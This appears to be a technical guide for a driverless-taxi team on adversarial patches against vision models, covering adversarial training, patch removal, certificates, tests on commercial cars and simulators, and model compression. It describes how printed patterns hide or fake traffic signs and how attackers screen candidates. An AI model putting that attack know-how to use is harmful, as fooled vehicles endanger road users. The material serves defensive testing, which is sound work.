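Adversarial training runs this kind of search while the model is still learning. With *θ* for the network's weights, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The maximum is the worst-case loss described earlier, and training adjusts the weights to minimize it. To train against patches, the team lets Δ(*x*) include large changes, but only within a small area of each object.

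Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, apply this to object detectors. Their program works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images. For each object, decide with a probability of one half whether to add a patch, and choose a random position for it. (If the position were always the same, the model could use the patch as a clue to the object's outline.)
2. Run the model and compute how the loss responds to the pixels and to the weights.
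3. Divide each patch into 64 squares and keep the half with the largest gradients, where changes do the most damage.
4. Change the pixels in those squares by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and all pixels in the image by up to 4/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the same images, building on the previous changes, then take the next batch.

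The usual method completes a search for an attack before each weight update, so a ten-step search requires eleven passes through the network per update instead of one. PBCAT uses each pass to improve both the attack and the model, so it needs an amount of computation comparable to standard training. But it also starts from a network that earlier researchers had trained adversarially. A team without such a network would have to train one, or use an existing one and check its origin.

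Li and colleagues tested person detection against attackers with full knowledge of the model, measuring average precision (AP), the single-class version of mAP. PBCAT raised AP from 37.3 to 77.6 against a patch, and from below 1 to 60.2 and 56.4 against two patterns that cover most of a person's clothing. AP on unaltered images fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

A model trained only with square patches scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly worse than the ordinary model. Adding the faint changes to the whole image raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. In a variant with 16 squares, doubling the width of the training patch reduced the score from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because the larger patch hides too much of the object for the model to learn from.

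The benefit also depends on the detector, so the headline figures may not apply to a team's own. PBCAT raised the score against the patch only from 53.9 to 58.0 on another design, but from 2.4 to 56.3 on a third. Nearly all of these tests were digital, although the PBCAT model also found people in adversarial clothing in most frames of four real videos.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training does not make a model slower to run in the vehicle, but it may make the model worse at ordinary driving. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a detector trained against stop-sign patches scored 53.9 on unaltered images of many kinds of objects, compared with 56.2 for the original.

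The loss of ordinary accuracy can be larger in other tasks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests models that identify a location from a camera image, which a vehicle can use to locate itself. After three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had reduced the share of correct first guesses by 9.5 points on one model and 6.9 on another. The paper's own method had reduced it by 2.2 and 1.4 points at the same stage. Plain adversarial training eventually produced slightly higher robustness, but lost roughly three times as much ordinary accuracy.

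Training a detector to resist attacks on one kind of object may not protect it when another is attacked. Training on stop signs cut the success rates of three stop-sign patches from 70–85% to 15–19%. It gave no useful protection against two patches worn by people, which had success rates of 68% and 65%, compared with 69% and 59% against the undefended detector.

Robustness gained by training on one attack may not extend to another attack on the same object. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained a stop-sign detector on images with sticker-like patterns. Its mAP score against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fell from 72.7 to 40.8. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results across attacks.

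There is little evidence on natural conditions. Chen and colleagues tested only random noise, so their results don't show how the detector would perform in fog. With random noise, the original stop-sign detector scored 70.5. Training on the one-step attack raised the score to 94.5, but training on sticker-like patterns lowered it to 55.1.

Chen and colleagues also retrained the model that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. With mixed adversarial training, the average error under a strong attack fell from 34 metres to 6 for cars within 20 metres. Under random noise, however, the retrained model placed cars 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close, an error that could cause needless braking. Its errors at that range under the other attacks were below 2 metres, so a team should repeat the random-noise test before drawing conclusions, but the result shows why a retrained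 model needs testing at every distance.

### Adding noise, cleaning images and removing patches

Ordinary augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs no search. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding random noise to the training images looked almost as effective, reducing the 34-metre distance error to 7 metres. But the researchers had prepared the attack images in advance, against the original model. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with digits, noise barely helped. Noise training is still worthwhile for noisy cameras, but it is weak protection against someone who can attack the retrained model.

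Input cleaning alters the image before it reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. JPEG compression, for example, removes faint detail, but a patch is large and colourful enough to survive. In Wu and colleagues' tests, compression lowered one stop-sign patch's success rate from 70% to 68% and raised another's from 73% to 75%. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), which smooths areas with abrupt changes in brightness, cut the second patch's rate from 73% to 52%. It also lowered the detector's score on unaltered images from 56.2 to 47.2, since real objects have sharp edges too.

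A generative model can instead reconstruct a plausible clean image. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this reduced the distance error from 34 metres to 5 but took one to two seconds per image. At 50 km/h, the taxi travels 14 to 28 metres in that time.

Patch detection methods look for the patch and cover it before the object detector runs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine cleaning and patch-removal methods on 94 types of patches and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average score for detecting people was 31. The best three methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76.

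NutNet protected the detector best even though NAPGuard located patches more accurately, so a defence needs more than accurate patch location. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, and in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image, which would cause a taxi to miss pedestrians.

Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of animals, were harder to remove. SAC, another patch remover, did not improve the score against one of them. But these patches did less harm, and undefended detectors still scored above 70. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the removers had been trained on too narrow a range of patches. After they retrained SAC on their larger collection, its score against a type of patch not in that collection rose from 4 to 71. The same training raised another remover's score on that patch only from 18 to 22.

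### Why good results disappear when the attacker adapts

In these benchmarks, the attacker usually designs the patch against the unprotected detector, and the defender then switches on the defence. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the search. If *c* is the cleaning step and *δ*₀ is a patch designed without it, then

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(f(c(x+\delta)),\,y)\ \ge\ L(f(c(x+\delta_0)),\,y)$$

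because *δ*₀ is only one of the patches the adaptive attacker can choose. A test with fixed patches therefore gives an optimistic picture of the defence, and a small change in the pattern may be enough to defeat it. To get past LGS, Zheng and colleagues explain, the attacker can simply require the pattern to be smooth.

The table compares scores for detecting people from two sets of tests on the same detector design, Faster R-CNN. Zheng and colleagues averaged scores over several fixed patches, while Li and colleagues used single attacks adapted to each defence, so small differences between the columns mean little.

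| Defence | Fixed patches (Zheng and colleagues) | Adaptive patch (Li and colleagues) | Adaptive clothing pattern (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 37 | 0.2 |
| LGS | 81 | 24 | 3.9 |
| NAPGuard | 86 | 47 | 2.2 |
| SAC | 66 | 57 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 68 | 64 | 2.3 |
| PBCAT | Not tested | 78 | 60 |

LGS is worse than no defence against an adaptive attacker, although it looks like one of the better defences in the first column. Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually irregular detail, works better against patches. A patch that avoids such detail is also somewhat less able to deceive the model. No cleaning or patch-removal method in the table works against the clothing pattern, which covers too much of the person to cut out.

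PBCAT's advantage is that, during training, it searches for patterns that fool the current model. It has no separate component for an attacker to bypass, but a stronger search could still find patterns that its training missed.

Some defences survive adaptive attacks because they are hard to optimise against. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks had little effect on PAD, and attribute this to the complexity of the large image model it uses. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because an attacker with a better search method might succeed.

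Wu and colleagues' AdROD randomly generates ten slightly different detectors for every image and shuffles small blocks of pixels differently for each one. Even an attacker who knows how AdROD generates detectors cannot predict which ones it will produce next. A standard stop-sign patch succeeded 73% of the time against the original detector and 20% of the time against AdROD. Adapting the patch to AdROD raised its success rate only to 26%.

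That result is encouraging, but when the researchers optimised a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, it worked in only about 22% of cases even on the undefended detector. A better optimiser might therefore do more damage. AdROD also takes 13 times as long as the original detector, which limits it to 5.4 images a second on the vehicle computer they tested. A second version runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It adds almost no computation until then, but it cannot recover a sign that the vehicle never detected.

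### The limit of a smoothing certificate

A certified defence provides a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer, however clever the attacker. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to many copies of an image, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the radius within which the answer cannot change:

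$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here *p*_A is the probability of the most common class and *p*_B is the probability of the second most common. The radius measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the noise is 0.5, and the classifier answers "stop" with probability 0.9 and "speed limit" with probability 0.1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so

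*R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values. If each changes by the full range of 1, the size of the change is √7,500, or about 87, which is 135 times the certified radius. Even changing one pixel's red value from 0 to 1 exceeds the radius.

More noise does not solve this. With the same probabilities, a radius of 87 would require noise of about 68 on a scale where the full brightness range is 1, which would leave nothing of the image. Greater agreement between the copies helps only a little. If all 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "stop", the team can put *p*_A at about 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.4.

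The guarantee ends at this small radius, but a patch that exceeds it may still fail to fool the model. Yan and Yin also cite a proof that, for any larger change, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer, so a better calculation from those probabilities alone cannot extend the guarantee to patches.

### Certificates that cover part of the image

Patch certificates instead apply to attacks confined to a limited area of the image, whatever the pattern within it. Suppose the attacker can place one patch of at most 50 by 50 pixels. The system makes many copies of the image and covers a different region in each, so that wherever the patch is, at least one copy hides it completely and gives a result that the patch cannot affect.

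To certify a pedestrian detector on an image, the team checks whether it finds the pedestrian under every one of these covers. If it does, and the system accepts a detection from any copy, no single patch of that size can hide the pedestrian. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker uses no more patches than the team allowed for. If 100 covers are enough for one patch, two patches require about 5,000 pairs of covers.
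- No patch is larger than the covers.
- Enough of the object remains visible. A cover of 50 by 50 pixels completely hides a distant stop sign that is 20 pixels wide.
- The attacker wants to hide an object. Accepting detections from any copy offers no protection against a patch that creates a false one.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker, a defence of this kind, took 97 times as long as the detector alone. On their vehicle computer, that would be about 1.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. Stop-sign patches still succeeded 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% without a defence. These patches were on the sign itself, so covering them also covered much of the sign.

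Zheng and colleagues compared defences under the restrictions that certificates require. With one patch and an older detector, YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 69 and NutNet, which offers no guarantee, scored 87. But an attacker who stays within the assumptions of ObjectSeeker's certificate cannot get around it, whereas NutNet lost much of its effect under adaptive attack.

### What to choose for signs and for pedestrians

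Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, score defences on whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, are understandable to people and use few resources. Adversarial training does well on speed and resources because it adds no computation in the vehicle. It adapts less well to new threats, so the choice of training attacks matters.

A team should train the sign recogniser adversarially, using several kinds of patches on every class of sign, combined with faint changes to the whole image. Signs are flat and have standard designs, so a program can easily place realistic patterns on them. The team should not train on stop-sign stickers alone, because doing so made Chen and colleagues' detector worse against other attacks. Before training starts, the team should also set a limit on how much ordinary accuracy the model may lose. It should then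 check that the model stays within that limit for each type of sign in clear weather, in fog and at night.

A masking certificate could be useful for the classifier that reads the sign after the detector has found it. A 64 by 64 pixel image of the sign has a hundredth as many pixels as a full 640 by 640 image, so classifying 100 masked copies would take roughly as much computing as processing one full image. The certificate would cover a single small sticker, but not Eykholt and colleagues' poster, their several separate stickers, or a patch that stops the detector from finding the sign, so the taxi still needs its map for those cases.

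Training like PBCAT's is the better choice for the pedestrian detector, and a certificate is much less useful. Adversarial clothing can cover most of a person, which exceeds the patch size a certificate assumes. No cleaning or patch-removal method in Li and colleagues' tests withstood such clothing. Removing suspicious areas is also riskier for pedestrians than for signs, because unusual coats are far more common than attacks and the method may erase the person wearing one.

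Even after this training, the model scores about 60 against adversarial clothing, far below the 95 for ordinary images. The team should therefore not let the camera alone decide that the road is clear, and should rely on LiDAR and radar to detect people the camera misses. If the vehicle's computer has spare capacity, a randomised defence such as AdROD could add protection. In tests with fixed patches on people, AdROD cut attack success rates from 69% to 17% and from 59% to 9%. However, Wu and colleagues reported adaptive attacks only on stop signs, so the team would first have to attack its own pedestrian detector with the defence switched on.

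## Testing the model and the whole vehicle under attack

Attacking the pedestrian detector shows whether it makes mistakes, but not whether the taxi hits anyone. A pattern succeeds at model level if it changes the model's output, but at system level only if it also changes what the complete vehicle function does, for example if the taxi drives through a stop sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a model miss more than 70% of its targets could still fail to affect a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

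### From recorded images to cars on sale

A team can work through five kinds of test, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Whether the model errs, on thousands of identical scenes | Printing, daylight and the vehicle's response |
| Printed objects in front of a real camera | Whether a pattern still works after printing, at various distances and in various light | Planning and braking |
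| Closed-loop simulation | Whether an error leads to a stop, a wrong turn or a crash | Real light and real sensors |
| Test track | How a real vehicle reacts at road speed | Ordinary traffic, most places and most weather |
| Commercial vehicle | Whether an attack works on a finished product | Why it works or fails, since the software is secret |

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors see next. If it brakes late at a junction, it is closer to the junction in the next image, so a small error can grow or correct itself. A simulator test is not necessarily closed-loop. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes placing patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator and giving a detector images from several viewpoints, but no vehicle steers or brakes in response to the detector's output.

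Even the simplest tests can give misleading results. In Li and colleagues' tests on recorded drives, a one-step attack cut one detector's score from 31.7 to 8.8, but a ten-step attack cut it only to 19.6. A ten-step attack should do at least as much damage, so a team that gets such a result should check the attack's settings before concluding that the model is robust.

A high success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports tests of patches on driving planners using recorded drives. In one drive, a patch with a random texture achieved a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate. But across the wider test, optimised patches raised the share of cases in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

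### Four commercial cars, thirty attacks

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the US. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they identify the cars only as C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, giving five functions to attack.

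The researchers chose three published methods for hiding a sign (RP2, SIB and FTE) because each had already transferred between models in physical tests. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt the methods. They designed each attack on two freely available detectors, which produced six patterns for each function and thirty combinations in all.

The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park in bright sunlight. For each combination, a driver approached the sign three times at 8 km/h (5 mph), from about 50 metres away. The attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed-limit sign when passing it.

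| Function attacked | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 |

Twenty-eight of the thirty combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models. But the other two defeated a function in a car on sale, hiding the stop sign from C2 in every run.

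The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. RP2 and SIB, which each produced one of the successful patterns, had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. FTE had reported a rate of 89.8% and a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it fooled none of the four cars.

However, three runs are very few. By the formula used earlier for rare road conditions, an attack that fails three times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The 28 unsuccessful combinations cannot all be near that limit, because they produced no success in 84 runs, but one or two could be moderately effective. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already gives the car several chances to detect the sign, so a few more runs would probably not change the result.

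They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate counts all sales by five brands, although they tested cars from only four, and assumes that different models from one brand behave alike.

### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues found that some cars react to signs that are no longer there. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 reacted to the missing sign in every run, but C1 never did. Wang and colleagues call this behaviour spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores the sign's type and position and deletes them only after passing that position. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for only about three seconds.

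To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. Suppose there are ten such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

A false sign needs to work only once. With the same probability at each moment, the chance of at least one success is

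1 − 0.1¹⁰ = 0.9999999999.

Even a false sign that works only 20% of the time at each moment would succeed in 89% of approaches.

Developers could require more evidence before the car stores a sign. If the car has to detect a sign at three of the ten moments, the weak false sign's success rate falls from 89% to 32%, but the hiding attack's rises from 35% to 93%. Developers face the same tradeoff when two sensors disagree.

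### Putting memory into the success rate

Few research teams can test several cars, so Wang and colleagues propose two metrics that estimate system-level success from model-level tests. SysHA applies to hiding attacks and SysAA to attacks that make a false sign appear:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\quad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

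Here *d* is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, divided into *n* segments. For segment *i*, *f* is the share of frames in which the attack works. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the minimum time the car must see the sign to store it. The car therefore has *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign, and the exponent divides these chances evenly among the segments.

The researchers printed the attacks and measured their effect on research models outdoors, at distances of 0 to 30 metres. They averaged the metric over speeds of 40 to 56 km/h and values of *t* up to one second.

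| Hiding attack | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP2 scores so low because it is weak at one range, between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames and the car gets another chance to detect it. Beyond 20 metres, it hid the sign in almost every frame.

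Memory can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Measured frame by frame, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its false sign. With memory included, the false sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. A refinement to another false sign raised its average success across frames by 22%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

SysHA can understate the danger of a hiding attack on a driverless taxi, because it counts the attack as failed if the sign is detected 8 metres away. That may be correct for a dashboard display, but at 50 km/h the taxi needs about 14 metres to stop, even with hard braking at 7 m/s². If the taxi has one chance to store the sign in each 5-metre segment, RP2's results give a 0.65% chance of hiding the sign all the way from 30 metres, but a 65% chance of hiding it until the taxi is 15 metres away. The team should therefore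 calculate attack success up to the last point where the vehicle can stop.

### Where independence fails

Both metrics multiply probabilities as if each moment were independent, but the car sees the same sign in the same light throughout its approach. Suppose a hiding pattern works at every moment on four days out of five, when the light suits it, and at half of the moments on the fifth day. Its average success at each moment is still 0.9, but the chance of hiding the sign at all ten moments is 80%, not the 35% calculated by assuming independence.

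The results from the cars suggest this dependence is strong, because every combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. If each run had a moderate, independent chance of success, some combinations would probably have succeeded in only one or two.

The formula also equates the chance of preventing storage with the share of hidden frames, but that chance depends on how the car's memory works. An attack that hides every second frame would always prevent storage if the car needs ten detections in a row, but would almost certainly fail if one detection is enough.

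Memory does not fully explain the car results either. C2, the only car that any of the six patterns fooled, has such memory, and C1 does not. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and four cars are too few to support a stronger claim. Differences between the cars' secret models may matter more.

Test speed may have contributed too. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 8 km/h, but in under 4 seconds at 50 km/h. By the researchers' formula, the slow approach gave the cars about six times as many chances to detect and store the sign. The same patterns might therefore hide signs more often at road speed.

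### A production car at road speed

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) report a much higher success rate on one unnamed production car. They drove it past altered speed-limit signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel's Negev desert and recorded its responses from its internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap.

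The 40% describes the best of many candidate signs, not a typical attack. The researchers generated about 1,500 candidates, displayed them on a television screen, and photographed them from several distances and angles. They then tested the photographs on a classifier that had not been used to design the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views, and the researchers chose the final signs from these by hand.

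Morgulis and colleagues also defined success differently. They counted an attack as successful if the car read the speed the attacker had chosen, or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, an effect they could not explain. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, which Wang and colleagues would have counted as a success. Because the 40% and the 6.67% measure different things, neither can confirm or refute the other.

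Newer evidence suggests that false signs can work on more than one make of car. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to design patterns that people see as logos or graffiti but models classify as traffic signs. The patterns fooled commercial systems from two leading brands in 97% of tests, across two types of sign and different positions. This result fits the prediction that memory favours false signs, although it does not isolate the effect of memory. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

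### Closed-loop tests in a simulator

The car tests recorded the output of sign recognition, but not how a vehicle responded to it. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two complete driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both agents combine cameras with LiDAR, but the attacks changed only the camera images. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another imitated the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

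Each agent drove a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Agent | Attack | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions |
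|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Transfuser | Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 65% | 11 |
| Transfuser | Blur in every eleventh frame | 36 | 100% | 2 |
| Transfuser | Severe strips in every frame | 0.26 | 0.26% | 0 |
| Interfuser | None | 74 | 74% | 0 |
| Interfuser | Blur in every frame | 1.5 | 9% | 2 |
| Interfuser | Blur in every eleventh frame | 70 | 100% | 0 |

Transfuser hit two vehicles even when blur affected only every eleventh frame, or fewer than two images a second. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's better results to a safety controller that limits its actions. The controller also made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time even when it was not under attack.

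Similar scores can result from very different failures. Transfuser scored almost the same with severe strips as with constant blur, but it got stuck after about 3 metres in one case and had eleven collisions in the other.

Small differences between scores mean little, because the researchers report only one result per setting on one route. Interfuser scored 100 with medium strips in every frame, which is better than it scored without an attack. Transfuser scored 23 with ghost objects in every frame, but 1 with ghost objects in every fourth frame. The effect may depend on whether the attack happens to cover something important, and the simulator has some randomness. The researchers would need many runs to separate these causes.

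Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three camera views and between successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per check. But they had trained it on the same three attacks, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about it. The detector ran on recorded simulator images and was not connected to the agents' brakes, so the result does not show how many collisions it would prevent.

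The test also contained too few unattacked images to estimate the rate of false alarms in service. None of the 1,780 images caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 checks a second.

### When other modules overrule the model

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed-style patches on three other CARLA agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. The attacker knew the camera model inside each agent but not the rules and controllers around it. The study did not test an attack detector.

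A patch on the road stopped all three agents before they completed the route. TCP stopped in each of three repeated trials. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, nor did a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

The patches changed the paths that the TCP and NEAT models predicted but did not steer either system off course. TCP has a rule that makes it follow the GPS route when the predicted path deviates too far from it. With this rule switched off, the vehicle left its lane. NEAT kept turning correctly even without its rules, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the error.

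Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The attackers had not designed their patches to get around the rule, though, so its value elsewhere is less certain. The rule also would not reject a false stop, because a stationary vehicle is still on its route. A taxi team should therefore test attacks that stop the vehicle separately from those that change its path.

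### From the simulator to the road

Simulation can overstate or understate the danger on a real road. Li and colleagues found that detectors trained on ordinary photographs performed poorly on CARLA's images, so they retrained the detectors on simulated scenes before attacking them. A team that does the same is no longer testing the network that will go into its vehicle. Results also vary with the simulated location. With an optimised patch on a car, one detector scored 16.5 in one CARLA town and 37.2 in another.

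Wong and colleagues switched off the lighting effects on their patches because the simulated daylight bleached the colours. Real sunlight might weaken such a patch, but an attacker could photograph the actual street and adjust the patch's colours to suit it. Sahu and colleagues simulated the images that a disturbed camera might produce, but did not test whether someone at the roadside could disturb a moving taxi's camera for long enough.

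A team can measure the gap between simulator and test-track results by running the same attacks in both. It could print ten patterns that ranged from weak to strong in the simulator, drive past each one ten times on the track, and compare the results at each distance. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours for 42 runs with one car, so at that rate 100 runs would take about five hours. If the patterns rank the same in both settings, the simulator can help the team choose which attacks to test on the track, but it still would not give the success rate on a public road.

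### How serious is the danger today?

The low transfer rate in the four-car study is good evidence that an attacker cannot print a published pattern and expect it to hide signs from most cars. The simulator tests also show that a wrong prediction does not always change the vehicle's path. A photograph of a sticker is therefore not enough to conclude that automated cars in general will run stop signs.

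But an attacker needs to fool only some cars. Two patterns hid stop signs from C2 every time, and other cars of that model with the same software probably have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues reported it to the manufacturer. An attacker could also rent the target model and try patterns until one works, much as Morgulis and colleagues screened their candidates. If each new pattern had a 1 in 15 chance of working, the overall rate in the four-car study, twenty patterns would give a 75% chance of at least one success. Both successes in that study were against C2's stop-sign function, so the actual chance could be much higher for that function and close to zero for the others.

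The second consideration should matter more to an operator whose taxis all run the same software, because anyone can watch how the taxis respond to a sign, and a pattern that works on one will probably work on the rest. The 6.67% also applies only to hiding attacks published between 2018 and 2022. Ma and colleagues' later result suggests that the team should give at least as much attention to false signs as to hidden ones, since a false sign could make a taxi brake hard in fast traffic.

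### What a test report should contain

- The attacker's knowledge: which models, rules and defences the attacker knew about, and whether the attacker could try patterns on the vehicle before the test.
- The selection of patterns: how many the team generated, how many it discarded, and how it chose the ones it printed.
- The definition of success, including whether an ignored sign counts.
- The number of repetitions, with the result of each run. No success in three runs leaves a possible rate of up to 63%, while no success in thirty leaves about 10%.
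- Speed, distance and light. The report should give results for each distance and mark the last point at which the vehicle could stop.
- Comparison runs without an attack and with a harmless patch of the same size.
- Adaptive attacks: whether the attacker optimised the pattern against the complete system, including its memory, map checks and attack detector.
- The effect on driving, with collisions, traffic violations, lane departures and unnecessary stops listed separately from any combined score.

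## Preparing the model for the vehicle's computer

A trained perception network is often too large or too slow for the taxi's computer, which has about a tenth of a second to process each image. Engineers therefore convert the network before release. Pruning removes weights or whole groups of neurons that seem to matter little. Quantisation stores numbers with less precision, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. A compiler then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip. The team packages the result, signs it and sends it to the vehicles.

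Each conversion changes the network's calculations. If the team tested it in fog and under attack before converting it, they tested a different model from the one running in the taxi.

### What compression does to robustness

Quantisation replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

$$\hat{w} = s\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 is rounded to 0.3. Many tools also round the values that pass between layers, after measuring their usual range on a small set of calibration images.

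Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, compared precision formats for five sizes of the YOLO12 detector, using everyday photographs instead of driving scenes. The table gives mAP scores for three sizes. The noise and blur scores are calculated from the percentage losses they report.

| Detector size | Precision | Clean | Noise | Blur |
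|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 32-bit | 40.5 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| Smallest | 8-bit | 33.3 | 13.1 | 28.9 |
| Medium | 32-bit | 52.3 | 35.7 | 45.8 |
| Medium | 8-bit | 48.5 | 31.0 | 43.2 |
| Largest | 32-bit | 55.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |
| Largest | 8-bit | 52.0 | 34.0 | 44.2 |

Running the largest detector at 8-bit precision lowered its score by 3 points on clean images and by 6 on noisy ones. The medium detector lost less on blurred images than on clean ones, so a team cannot predict the loss in one condition from the loss in another. Adding degraded images to the calibration set raised the largest detector's score on noisy images to 36.2 but lowered its score on clean images to 50.3. It did not consistently help detectors of other sizes.

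Using 16-bit numbers barely reduced accuracy. In Karimov and colleagues' timings, the 16-bit version was also slightly faster than the 8-bit version at every detector size, although they describe 8-bit precision as the fastest option. The largest detector took 18.2 milliseconds per image at 16 bits, 18.4 at 8 bits and 61.3 at 32 bits. 8-bit arithmetic may be faster on other chips, so a team should time both on the vehicle's computer before accepting the 8-bit version's loss of accuracy.

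Pruning can also do more damage in bad conditions than in good ones. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested LiDAR detectors on scans with simulated rain, snow, noise, and missing or extra points. These are their results for detecting cars with one design, PointRCNN:

| Version | Clean score | Corrupted score | Time per scan | Memory |
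|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, retrained with corrupted scans | 80.0 | 64.7 | 46.9 ms | 408 MB |
| Small weights removed | 62.8 | 49.2 | 47.0 ms | 440 MB |
| Small weights removed in several rounds | 77.9 | 62.3 | 47.5 ms | 440 MB |
| Whole channels removed | 77.8 | 56.8 | 45.6 ms | 331 MB |
| Han and colleagues' narrower network | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 ms | 188 MB |

Removing whole channels (groups of values that a layer computes together) lowered performance by 2 points on clean scans and 8 on corrupted ones. Removing individual weights saved neither time nor memory. Differences in training may explain part of these gaps, and Han and colleagues did not compare the versions at the same computing budget.

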